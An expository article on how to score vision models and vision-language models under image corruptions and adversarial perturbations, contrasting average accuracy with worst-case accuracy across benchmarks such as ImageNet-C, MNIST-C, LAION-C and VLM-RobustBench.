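SqueezeNet, a compact network, has an mCE of 104.4%, slightly worse than AlexNet. This average is a fair summary of its performance on 14 of the 15 corruption types, where its CEs are between 97% and 109%. But on JPEG-compressed images it makes 34% more mistakes than AlexNet, even though it makes fewer on clean images.

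Progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 was uneven as well. The error rate fell by about 20 points on clean images. It fell by 28 points in fog, but by only 9 under glass blur and 10 under elastic distortion.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also found that a remedy for one corruption can make the average worse. When they ran a denoising filter on each image before ResNet-50 classified it, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They attributed the rise to the filter removing fine detail even from images without noise, which blurred them slightly and cancelled the gains on noisy images.

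### A reversal that disappears

VGG-19 with batch normalisation (a technique that rescales the signals inside a network) has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 81.6%, compared with 84.7% for ResNet-18, and lower is better. But its highest corruption error (CE) on any one corruption is 94%, compared with 91% for ResNet-18. This looks like the conflict between A and B, where one model has the better mean score and the other has the better minimum score.

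By error rate, though, VGG-19 with batch normalisation is better than ResNet-18 both on average and in the worst condition. Both networks make the most mistakes under impulse noise, where VGG-19 gets 81.2% of the images wrong and ResNet-18 84.0%, a difference too large to be due to rounding.

The apparent reversal comes from dividing each network's error rate by AlexNet's. Glass blur gives VGG-19 with batch normalisation one of its two highest CEs, and the network does make more mistakes there than ResNet-18 (77.6% against 75.2%). But both networks have a higher error rate under some other corruption.

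All seven networks have their highest error under impulse noise. Ranking them by that error gives the same order as ranking them by average error, apart from a tie between AlexNet and VGG-11. The worst-case score therefore adds almost nothing to the average when choosing among these seven.

### Which corruption is the worst?

ResNet-50 has its highest error rate and its highest CE under different corruptions, and relative CE points to a third:

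| Measure | Worst corruption | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Impulse noise | 76.6% |
| Accuracy drop | Impulse noise | 52.7 points |
| CE | Glass blur | 89% |
| Relative CE | Elastic distortion | 146% |

For a single model, error rate and accuracy drop rank the corruptions in the same order, because the drop subtracts each corrupted accuracy from the same clean accuracy. Corruption error (CE) can rank them differently because it divides the model's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's. The highest CE marks the corruption on which the model has the smallest proportional improvement over AlexNet.

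Relative CE can be very large when AlexNet's accuracy drop is small. AlexNet loses only 21 points under elastic distortion, compared with 49 under impulse noise. ResNet-50 loses 31 points under elastic distortion, so its relative CE is highest there, even though it loses far more points under impulse noise. SqueezeNet's relative CE for JPEG compression is 229% for the same reason.

Accuracy drop can also mislead when used to compare models. Under impulse noise, VGG-19 with batch normalisation loses 55.4 points and ResNet-18 loses 53.8, so ResNet-18 has the smaller worst drop. But ResNet-18 still makes more mistakes under that corruption, and its drop is smaller only because its clean accuracy is lower.

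The error rate is the better measure for someone who has to use a model, because errors cause the harm. CE is more useful to a researcher who wants to know where progress has lagged, but it depends on the reference model. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces AlexNet as the reference with a version of CLIP, OpenAI's family of models trained to match images with captions. A corruption that this version handles badly will then look mild for every other model.

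### Training on noise, and what it does to fog and contrast

Some training methods raise the average but sharply lower accuracy under one or two corruptions. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, including adding random Gaussian noise to the training images, adversarial training, and AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of image transformations. They removed brightness and contrast changes from AutoAugment because the test includes both.

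Each network was tested on 15 corruption types at five severities. The corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise and frost. Mean corruption error (mCE) is measured relative to the normally trained network.

| Training | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy | Fog | Contrast | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 77.3% | 54.3% (impulse noise) | 90.0% | 82.3% | 100% |
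| With noise | 82.9% | 57.0% (contrast) | 71.9% | 57.0% | 98% |
| Adversarial | 81.0% | 68.8% (impulse noise) | 72.6% | 77.0% | 108% |
| AutoAugment | 86.1% | 70.7% (pixelation) | 94.6% | 95.3% | 64% |

Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, mostly through large gains under noise, but it lowered accuracy by 25 points under contrast changes and 18 points in fog. The minimum, the lowest accuracy on any corruption type, also rose, from 54.3% to 57.0%, because the normally trained network was weakest under impulse noise and noise training fixed that. Since both scores improved, only a comparison of each corruption type shows that the method created a new weak spot.

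The noise-trained and adversarially trained networks are a real example of the conflict between A and B. The noise-trained network's average score is about two points higher, but its minimum is almost twelve points lower. If contrast changes make up more than about 15% of the corrupted images and the other 14 corruption types are equally common, the adversarially trained network has the higher expected accuracy.

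Adversarial training also raises average accuracy while making mCE worse. The normally trained network makes very few mistakes on brightened or foggy images, so dividing by its error rate magnifies any increase in error on them. Fog raises the error rate from 10.0% to 27.4%, a CE of 273%, and the CE for brightness is 255%. The mean CE for the other 13 corruption types is 84%, so without these two, adversarial training would look like a clear improvement.

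Averaging over severities can also make a large drop in accuracy at one severity look smaller. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial training lowered accuracy at the strongest contrast setting from 85.7% to 55.3%.

### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the trade-off with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. Low-frequency waves carry broad, gradual changes of light, and high-frequency waves carry fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies. Noise adds a lot of fine detail by comparison, while fog and contrast changes mainly alter the broad pattern. A network trained on noisy images learns to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad pattern, which makes it better at classifying noisy images but worse at classifying foggy ones.

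Several experiments support this account. One compared a normally trained network, a noise-trained network and an adversarially trained network on images with noise of a fixed strength added at chosen frequencies. When the noise was only at the lowest frequencies, the normally trained network made fewer than half as many mistakes as the other two. When it was at high frequencies, the other two did far better.

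A network that filters out high frequencies from its input provides more direct evidence. It was trained without noise but showed a similar trade-off. Compared with normal training, its accuracy was higher under glass blur (87.7% versus 56.8%) but lower in fog (81.9% versus 90.0%) and under contrast changes (69.2% versus 82.3%).

The explanation works less well at low frequencies. Training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog lowered accuracy in the thickest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%, when it should have helped if matching frequencies were enough. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore fine detail fairly easily, but not the low frequencies that make up most of a natural image. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training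 method and architecture, so the effect of noise training on one network may not hold for another.

AutoAugment avoided most of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, improving accuracy under every corruption type except pixelation, where it lost 2.5 points. On ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested five networks under 12 of the corruption types. AutoAugment had the highest average accuracy, 58.8% against 50.9% for normal training. But its lowest accuracy, under zoom blur, was 34.0%, while normal training's lowest was 36.6%, the best minimum of the five. Each method has only one result, so a gap of less than three points might not reappear if the networks were retrained.

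### Defences against attacks, tested on handwritten digits

Adversarial training had a mixed record on CIFAR-10 and did much worse on MNIST-C, a benchmark of corrupted handwritten digits. Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and kept 15, including shifts, stripes and fog, that damage accuracy in different ways. They compared an ordinary small network with three adversarially trained ones and two alternative designs. All six classified at least 98.4% of the clean digits correctly.

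| Model | Average accuracy, 15 types | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.7% | 56.3% (shifted digit) |
| Adversarial training, first network | 78.8% | 44.6% (brightness) |
| Adversarial training, second network | 77.5% | 10.4% (brightness) |
| Second network, different attack method | 80.0% | 31.0% (brightness) |
| Capsule network | 76.1% | 16.3% (fog) |
| ABS, a generative model | 81.4% | 24.4% (stripe) |

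The averages here exclude the clean images, which Mu and Gilmer include in theirs. The ordinary network ranks first on both the average and the minimum. ABS ranks second on the average but fourth on the minimum.

The ordinary network classifies 97.3% of the brightened digits correctly. The second adversarially trained network classifies only 10.4% correctly, about the same as random guessing, although its average score is 77.5%. Mu and Gilmer cite earlier research which found that the first adversarially trained network resists attacks by treating each pixel as either black or white, with a cut-off near the middle. This works against small changes because nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white. Brightening is a larger change and could plausibly push the background across the cut-off.

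The defences helped on some corruptions. Adversarial training raised accuracy on digits reduced to their outlines from 67.2% to between 79.8% and 82.6%.

A later defence was also weak on brightened images. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) scores models by average certified radius, the average size of the pixel change that provably cannot alter a correct answer. Its method had the highest mean radius over the MNIST-C corruptions, but on brightened digits its radius was 0.319, while a rival method reached 0.606.

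Training a network on some corruptions does not generally protect it against others. Mu and Gilmer trained the ordinary network on 30 of their 31 corruptions and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each corruption. Average accuracy on the left-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy rose from 56.3% to 87.4% for shifted digits but fell from 91.5% to 75.4% for the stripe.

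### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

Recent pretrained models still handle some corruptions much worse than others. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports CLIP's accuracy on all 15 ImageNet-C corruption types. CLIP averages 25.7%, with 55.0% for brightness and 13.0% for Gaussian noise. The paper also tests TDA, a method that adapts a model to new images while the model is in use. TDA leaves the average almost unchanged, at 25.8%, but lowers accuracy under Gaussian noise to 9.6% and raises it under pixelation from 33.0% to 38.8%.

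Noise seems to be a general problem for CLIP. *SwordBench* (2026) found that Gaussian and shot noise were the only corruptions that consistently lowered accuracy across several versions of the model. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) traces part of the weakness to a preprocessing step. Before an image enters a network, software subtracts a fixed number from each colour channel and divides the result by another. Replacing CLIP's numbers with those common in other vision models improved its robustness to noise.

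Larger models do better, but the improvement varies by corruption. *NEO* (2025) tests two sizes of vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The small one classified 32% to 36% of images correctly under impulse noise, depending on the adaptation method, and 23% to 26% under glass blur. The large one reached 64% to 65% under impulse noise and 44% to 46% under glass blur, so the gap between the two corruptions roughly doubled. Impulse noise was the worst type for all seven of the original networks, but not for either transformer.

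New architectures can also improve accuracy under some corruptions while reducing it under others. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) presents a model that selects which parts of an image to process, and claims that it outperforms DeiT, a standard vision transformer, at every severity. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, the model is more accurate than DeiT under noise, weather and JPEG compression. But it is less accurate under zoom blur at all five severities, and at the strongest contrast setting its accuracy is 14.6%, compared with 19.5% for DeiT.

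LAION-C is the best source on distortions that web-trained models are unlikely to have seen. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions, such as covering an image with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on sorting the images into 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. The table shows a selection.

| Model or person | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
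|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% (mosaic) |
| CLIP ViT-L, with further training | 57.8% | 22.4% (stickers) |
| Best human observer | 55.2% | 35.7% (stickers) |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 36.5% (stickers) |
| BEiT-v2-L | 47.7% | 11.8% (geometric shapes) |
| ViT-B | 47.1% | 17.6% (stickers) |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 19.9% | 7.0% (stickers) |

CLIP has a higher average than GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024, but its minimum is 14 points lower. BEiT-v2-L and ViT-B have nearly equal averages, but BEiT-v2-L is weaker with geometric shapes (11.8%, against 43.8% with stickers) and ViT-B is weaker with stickers (17.6%, against 42.4% with geometric shapes). The sticker and shape scores need some caution because they are inconsistent across the paper's tables. For one large CLIP model, one table gives 64.4% with geometric shapes, while the scores by intensity in another table average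 12.3%.

These results do not show that the gap between average and worst-case accuracy is narrowing in general. On LAION-C, the gap is 13 percentage points for ResNet-50, 19 for EVA-G and 35 for CLIP. ResNet-50's gap is small mainly because its average accuracy is only 20%, so its worst-case accuracy can't be much lower. On ImageNet-C, the original ResNet-50's lowest accuracy is 60% of its average, and CLIP's is 51%. That comparison is fair only if both sets of scores cover the same corruption severities.

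Some evidence points the other way. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) includes scores for shot noise, motion blur and snow. A ResNet-50's accuracy varies by up to 12 points across the three, while the accuracy of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, varies by only about 6. Three corruption types are too few to settle the question, particularly without glass blur, and the overall ImageNet-C score in *DINOv3* can't settle it either.

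### What synthetic corruptions cannot show

A score at high severity may be a poor measure of a model's ability to recognise objects. *SwordBench* leaves out severity five because the corruption often hides the object completely. A model can sometimes still give the right answer. In LAION-C's strongest sticker setting, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet the best models beat the best human observer. Li and colleagues suspect that these models use what remains of the background. That would work for a boat on water but could fail when an object appears somewhere unusual.

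The corruptions in ImageNet-C aren't entirely separate. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has some compression damage, which may slightly lower a model's score on noise. Yin and colleagues avoided this on ImageNet by applying the corruptions in memory.

The larger doubt is whether performance under synthetic corruption predicts performance under the real kind. Agnihotri and colleagues compared segmentation models on artificially corrupted street scenes and on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and night. Average accuracy across the synthetic types correlated at 0.76 with the real results, where 1 is a perfect match. The lowest synthetic score predicted the real results slightly better than the average did, which is a modest reason to report it.

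The match was much less reliable for single conditions. The correlation between performance in synthetic and real snow was 0.87, but it was 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between synthetic brightness changes and real night scenes. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, with a correlation of 0.68. So if a segmentation model scores lowest on synthetic fog, that is a reason to test it in real fog, but not a good estimate of how it will perform there.

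## Vision-language models tested under many corruptions

Robustness tests for vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, are usually multiple-choice. The score is the model's accuracy, measured on clean images and again on corrupted ones.

### How VLM-RobustBench scores a model

For VLM-RobustBench, Saxena and colleagues altered images in 49 ways, including noise, blur, weather, rotation, watermarks, blocked areas and changes of resolution. They applied 42 of these changes at three severities. The other seven, such as a mirror flip, are either on or off, which makes 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 conditions. All 11 models tested are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The main comparison includes nine, and results for two that write out their reasoning before answering appear separately.

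The questions come from MMBench and MMMU-Pro, which has professional-level questions with ten options each. Saxena and colleagues sampled a fifth of each collection, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The percentages in their results fit 853 and 324 scored questions better, and they don't explain the difference.

They report several scores alongside the mean because mean accuracy "can mask severity-specific and tail failures". Here, $\Delta_c$ is the accuracy drop in condition $c$.

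- The worst-case drop is the largest $\Delta_c$ over all 133 conditions.
- The severe-failure rate is the share of the 133 conditions in which $\Delta_c$ exceeds a tenth of the model's clean accuracy. For a model with a clean accuracy of 88.4%, that is a drop of more than 8.84 points.
- Worst@Low is the largest $\Delta_c$ among the 42 corruptions at low severity.

Because a model can answer some questions from the text alone, the benchmark's own mean score divides every drop by the model's visual gain, which is its clean accuracy minus its accuracy without the image:

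$$\text{mean relative drop} = \frac{1}{133}\sum_{c} \frac{\Delta_c}{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}}$$

If this ratio reaches 100% in some condition, the corrupted image is no more useful than no image. The paper calls the ratio relative corruption error, but it differs from ImageNet-C's relative CE, which divides by AlexNet's drop.

### A good mean and the largest worst-case drop

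The table shows the MMBench results, ordered by mean relative drop. The lowest accuracy is clean accuracy minus the worst-case drop.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean relative drop | Worst-case drop (points) | Lowest accuracy | Severe-failure rate | Worst@Low (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 3.5% | 29.4 | 61.3% | 3.8% | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 3.9% | 26.3 | 62.1% | 3.8% | 7.0 |
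| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 4.4% | 33.9 | 54.5% | 4.5% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 5.2% | 30.2 | 60.0% | 5.3% | 8.3 |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 5.5% | 33.1 | 55.4% | 4.5% | 7.4 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 6.0% | 29.4 | 57.2% | 9.0% | 9.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 6.4% | 32.1 | 53.2% | 8.3% | 10.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 6.5% | 31.7 | 57.4% | 8.3% | 9.6 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 7.7% | 30.5 | 55.8% | 9.8% | 10.8 |

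Molmo2-8B has a good mean but the largest worst-case drop. It is also second best on Worst@Low and fails severely in only six of the 133 conditions. Gemma-3-12B starts from a lower clean score than Molmo2-8B and falls to 53.2%, the lowest accuracy, so a user who counts mistakes would rank Gemma last.

Molmo2-8B and InternVL3.5-14B are a real example of the conflict between A and B. Molmo's average accuracy over the 133 conditions is about 2.3 points higher than InternVL's, but its lowest accuracy is 2.7 points lower. By the earlier break-even formula, InternVL3.5-14B becomes the better choice only if Molmo's worst condition makes up nearly half of the images. For most uses, choosing between these two by mean accuracy would therefore give the right model.

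Strong upsampling, in which software enlarges an image sixfold by adding pixels between the existing ones, causes the largest drop for all nine models. The worst-case column therefore compares the models on this one condition. The largest of 133 measured drops also tends to overstate the true largest drop. Strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, is the second most damaging condition for every model, but the models rank differently on it. Molmo2-8B has only the fourth-largest drop, and Qwen3-VL-4B, which has the smallest worst-case drop in the table, has the third-largest.

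Saxena and colleagues recommend the worst-case drop and severe-failure rate for judging the risk of using a model, and mCE for ranking models. They compute mCE with Gemma-3-12B as the reference. Qwen3-VL-8B rises from fourth place to second on mCE because its clean accuracy is high, and Molmo2-8B falls to fourth.

### Mild changes that cost more than strong ones

Most mild corruptions barely affect accuracy. At low severity, accuracy fell by at most one point or rose in 304 of the 378 combinations of nine models and 42 corruptions. At high severity, the same was true of 94 combinations. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points in 58 of all 1,197 combinations of model and condition.

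| Change to the image | Average drop over nine models (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong upsampling | 30.7 |
| Strong elastic distortion | 25.3 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 |
| Removal of colour | 3.2 |
| Strong brightness reduction | 1.6 |

Mild glass blur lowers scores five times as much as cutting brightness to a tenth, although a person would find the dark image harder to read. The 1.6-point drop for reduced brightness needs some caution, because another part of the paper gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen models alone. Mild glass blur still lowers those models' scores more, by 7.0 points. Strong JPEG compression, which was a particular weakness of SqueezeNet on ImageNet-C, lowers the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one point.

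Glass blur also does less damage as its severity rises. The InternVL models lose 9.8 points at low severity and 7.1 at high, possibly because glass blur both smooths the image and shuffles nearby pixels. The benchmark raises severity by smoothing more, which may hide some of the shuffling. Saxena and colleagues chose the severity levels separately for each corruption, so the labels only rank versions of the same corruption and don't put "low" glass blur and "high" darkening on a common scale. The comparison is a reason to include mild settings in tests, but it can't show that models are more sensitive to one kind of change than to an equally large change of another kind.

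Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is that these models process an image as a grid of small patches. Warping or resampling changes the pattern inside each patch, while darkening mostly preserves it. They don't test this explanation directly.

Apart from the two most damaging conditions, the model families have different weaknesses. Under strong shot noise, Gemma drops 12.9 points and the InternVL models drop 12.4, but the Molmo models drop only 5.6 and the Qwen models 5.1. For a camera that works in low light, Molmo2-8B would be a better choice than its worst-case drop suggests.

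### Do flips and inverted colours belong in a safety score?

Flipping an image can change the correct answer to a question about it. If a question asks which of two people stands on the left, mirroring the photograph swaps them, but the benchmark keeps the original answer key. A model that describes the mirrored picture correctly is then marked wrong. Inverting the colours causes the same problem for a question about the colour of a car. Some of the 10-point drops may therefore come from correct answers to a changed image, and the paper reports no check for this.

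These changes also rarely come from the scene. Bad weather doesn't invert an image's colours, and a mirrored image usually means that software handled the file wrongly. A developer can test for such a fault and fix it, which isn't possible with fog. Upsampling is also partly fixable, since the developer often controls the size of the image that reaches the model.

Removing the flips and inversion would not change any worst-case drop in the table, because all of those drops come from upsampling. Removing all seven on-or-off changes would lower the average relative drop across the nine models only slightly, from about 5.4% to 5.1%. The count of large failures would change more, since nine of the 58 drops above 10 points come mostly or entirely from vertical flips and inverted colours. For safety, scoring software faults separately, using only questions whose correct answers stay the same after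 the change, would be more useful than including them in a total with rain and noise.

### Questions that hardly need the image

Seeing the image adds an average of only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 46.7 on MMBench, which makes the mean relative drop harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-4B has a mean relative drop of −6.8%, so its accuracy was slightly higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. But in its worst condition it lost 7.4 points, more than the 7.1 it gains from seeing the image, so it would have done a little better without the image.

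The worst-case drop can also hide differences between models. Gemma-3-12B loses at most 9.9 points on MMMU-Pro and InternVL3.5-14B at most 9.6, but Gemma fails severely in 27.1% of the conditions and InternVL3.5-14B in 9.0%. The severe-failure rate measures how widespread the damage is, although its threshold is lower for models with lower clean accuracy (3.3 points for Gemma and 4.2 for InternVL3.5-14B).

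The two models that write out their reasoning can lose nearly all of their advantage in the worst case. On clean MMMU-Pro images, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scores 50.0% and the ordinary version 35.2%. Averaged over the 133 conditions, the reasoning version still leads by about 11 points, but under strong upsampling it scores 26.9% and the ordinary version 26.3%. The smaller reasoning model follows the same pattern. Extra reasoning can't recover details that the model didn't extract from the image. A buyer who compared only the averages wouldn't know that the advantage depends on a readable image.

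### Correct answers with less support

An accuracy drop is the share of answers that corruption turns from right to wrong, minus the share it turns from wrong to right. At high severity on MMMU-Pro, these shares were 4.5% and 2.8% of all answers. Accuracy therefore fell by 1.7 points, although 7.3% of answers switched between right and wrong.

Bench-C, a benchmark that Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) present in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, also looks at answers that stay correct. It combines 849 multiple-choice questions with 19 corruption types at five severities. For each of 13 open models, Sui and colleagues recorded the probability that the model gave to every option. They then measured the mismatch between confidence and correctness:

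$$C = \left|\,\mathbf{1}[\text{top answer is correct}] - p_{\max}\right|$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top answer, and the first term is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 90% on a clean image and 55% on a blurred one. Its accuracy on the question doesn't change, but $C$ rises from 0.10 to 0.45.

Across all models and corruptions, 39.9% of the answers were right both before and after corruption, 12.0% turned from right to wrong, and 4.8% turned from wrong to right. The rest were wrong both times. Among the answers that stayed right, $C$ rose by 0.019 on average, so the probability of the correct option fell by an average of 1.9 percentage points. This drop is small, but neither mean accuracy nor worst-corruption accuracy measures it. The average also doesn't show whether a few answers lost most of their probability.

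Sui and colleagues combine the change in $C$ with a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the options, and penalise a model that becomes more confident as it becomes less reliable. Falcon2 lost the least accuracy of the 13 models (4.0 points), but mPLUG-Owl3, which lost 4.9 points, had the best combined score.

To make differences between models easier to see, Sui and colleagues selected questions on which three small models changed their answers under corruption, so the percentages above don't estimate everyday failure rates. The probabilities are raw model outputs that nobody has checked against actual success rates, so they are better for comparing a model with itself than with other models.

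### Corrupted video

Averages over video questions can also mislead, because questions about the same scene can differ in importance. In *GRAPE-Bench*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models on 10,841 corrupted video samples with three multiple-choice questions each. The first question is a basic judgement, such as whether a car stopped at a red light, and the third requires the most reasoning. They applied each of the 12 corruption types at one fixed strength. The table shows the losses for the four types applied to driving scenes.

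| Simulated condition | Average drop (points) | Range over 23 models | First question | Third question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 9.5 | 6.4 to 11.9 | 13.9 | 6.7 |
| Rain | 8.9 | 6.1 to 12.0 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Fog | 8.7 | 5.0 to 12.6 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| Night | 6.4 | 4.5 to 9.4 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

He and colleagues warn that they applied the types to different videos, so the ranking describes these clips and settings, not the weather types in general. Snow's lead of 0.8 points over fog could come from harder clips. The largest loss, 20.1 points, was among the other eight types, which were applied to scenes from daily life. It occurred when smudges partly obscured the view, as on dirty glass. This type was the worst for all 23 models, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, but it was measured on only one set of clips at one strength.

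Scores on the basic questions fell the most under 11 of the 12 corruption types. He and colleagues caution that models do worse on the hard questions to begin with, which leaves less room for a drop. But the basic questions may also matter most for safety. When Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, rated the safety relevance of similar questions about real driving footage, the first questions averaged 73 out of 100 and the third questions 52. If the corrupted set follows the same pattern, pooling all three questions understates the losses that matter most.

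Ranking models by their drop in accuracy can again give conflicting results where ranking them by accuracy does not. InternVL3.5-38B loses less than Qwen3.8-27B on average (8.3 points against 9.1) but more behind dirty glass (20.6 against 16.4). Qwen3.8-27B is more accurate both overall (76.0% against 74.0%) and behind dirty glass (70.0% against 64.0%).

Model rankings also differed between simulated and real weather. Gemma 4-31B beat Cosmos-Reason2-32B by 3.4 to 7.0 points in each of the four simulated driving conditions, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points on footage of real rain, snow, night and fog. The real footage has different scenes and questions, so the reversal can't be attributed to the simulation alone.

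### Closed models

Evidence is thinner for closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service. He and colleagues tested six of them, but only on the real footage. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8% overall and 86.3% in rain, its weakest condition. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.4% overall and 84.2% in rain, also its weakest condition. Each model's minimum is close to its mean. Nobody can refilm the same drive in clear weather, so the results don't show how much the weather reduced accuracy.

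*Modality Fault Lines* tests 14 models, including six closed Gemini models from Google, on clean and corrupted inputs. Its 273 examples combine text, sound and images or video. At the highest severity, the Gemini models lost an average of 1.5 to 3.2 points over seven image corruptions. Noise caused the largest drop for all six, between 8.9 and 15.6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate on clean inputs, lost 10.6 points under noise and less than 2 under each of the other six corruptions. Closed models, at least in this family, therefore also show a gap between average and worst-case robustness. The drops may be smaller than on a purely visual test, because a model can sometimes answer from the text or sound.

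The study's worst-variant accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the random versions of one corruption, while worst-corruption accuracy is the lowest over different corruptions. If three random noise patterns of the same strength give accuracies of 75%, 74% and 67%, the mean is 72% and the worst-variant accuracy is 67%. A model's accuracy can vary little between noise patterns and still be much lower under noise than in fog. VLM-RobustBench uses one fixed random version per image, so its worst-case drops don't include variation between random versions.

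Neither the Gemini results nor the real driving footage includes strong upsampling or elastic distortion, the two corruptions that hurt the open models most. Molmo2-8B's 34-point drop therefore cannot be used to predict how far a closed model would fall in the same test.

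## Classifiers tested against several kinds of attack

An attacker can study a model and pick the attack it handles worst, whereas fog is equally common whichever model a camera uses. Suppose the invented models A and B face 15 types of attack instead of 15 corruptions. A again scores 80% under every type, while B scores 85% under 14 types and 20% under the other. An attacker who knows B's weakness will use that type every time, so B's accuracy falls to 20%, whatever its average across the 15 types.

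An average can still be appropriate if attackers don't adapt. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) defines the error against several attacks in more than one way, including as the expected error when the defender knows how often each type occurs. This would suit an image filter whose opponents all reuse the same few published tools. But attack frequencies are less dependable than weather frequencies, because attackers have a reason to switch once a defence blocks the common type.

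### Average and maximum risk

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give formulas for both cases. Let $S$ be the set of changes that one type of attack allows. The adversarial risk of model $f$ is its error rate when the attacker can make any change $r$ in that set:

$$R(f;S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{r\in S}\mathbf{1}[f(x+r)\neq y]\right]$$

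An image $x$ with label $y$ counts as an error if even one allowed change makes the model misclassify it. For $n$ types of attack with sets $S_1$ to $S_n$, the average and maximum risks are

$$R^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(f;S_i), \qquad R^{\text{max}} = R(f;\,S_1\cup\dots\cup S_n).$$

The maximum is taken separately for each image, so the maximum risk can exceed the highest of the $n$ error rates. Suppose one type of attack makes a model misclassify 30 images out of 100, and another type 40. The average risk is 35%. The maximum risk is the error rate against an attacker who can choose the type of attack for each image, so it counts every image in either group. It could be anything from 40%, if the 30 images are all among the 40, to 70%, if the two groups don't overlap.

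Tramèr and Boneh think the average most clearly shows the trade-off between robustness to different types of attack, but they prefer the maximum for security. One minus the maximum risk is the per-image worst-case accuracy, which can't exceed the model's lowest accuracy under any single type. Researchers who work on attacks usually call this union accuracy, but *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union robustness" for the average of two accuracies, which can be much higher than the true union accuracy.

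### Mutually exclusive perturbations

Tramèr and Boneh also asked whether one model can resist several types of attack. They call two types of attack "mutually exclusive perturbations" if robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other, and they prove that such pairs exist in a simple artificial problem.

The types differ in how they limit the size of a change. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single pixel or feature, so an attacker can alter all of them slightly. An $\ell_1$ limit caps the total change, so an attacker can alter a few of them a lot. (An $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the ordinary geometric distance, lies in between.)

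In the artificial problem, a classifier must choose between two labels. Each data point has one strong feature that usually points to the correct label, and many weak features that each lean only slightly towards it. A classifier that uses only the strong feature resists small changes to everything, but a large change to that one feature defeats it. A classifier that adds up the weak features has the opposite problem: a large change to one feature hardly affects the sum, while small changes to all of them reverse it. For attacks of suitable size, Tramèr and Boneh prove that every possible classifier has

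$$R^{\text{avg}} \ge \tfrac{1}{2},$$

which is no better than giving the same answer every time. If a classifier's error under one type is 10%, its error under the other must be at least 90%.

An average over two types of attack shows this conflict, but an average over 15 may not, because a model can fail completely against one type and still have a high average.

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the conflict between robustness to different attacks is less extreme for real images. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several types of attack at once usually raised error by 5 to 10 points compared with training against each type alone. They also found a similar conflict between robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts of the image.

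In a later experiment, the conflict ran mostly in one direction. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, took a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, trained it further on one attack type at a time, and measured how its accuracy changed under the others. Training against attacks with a size limit improved accuracy under most "semantic" attacks, which include deliberately damaging versions of snow, fog and blur. But training against most semantic attacks lowered accuracy under the size-limited ones. Added up over all pairs of types, the losses were larger than the gains.

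### Training against three types at once

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train a model against several types of attack. The model can train on the attacked images of every type, which averages over the attacks, or on only the most damaging version of each image, which takes the maximum. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, added a third method, multi steepest descent (MSD), which uses all the attack types together to construct each training example.

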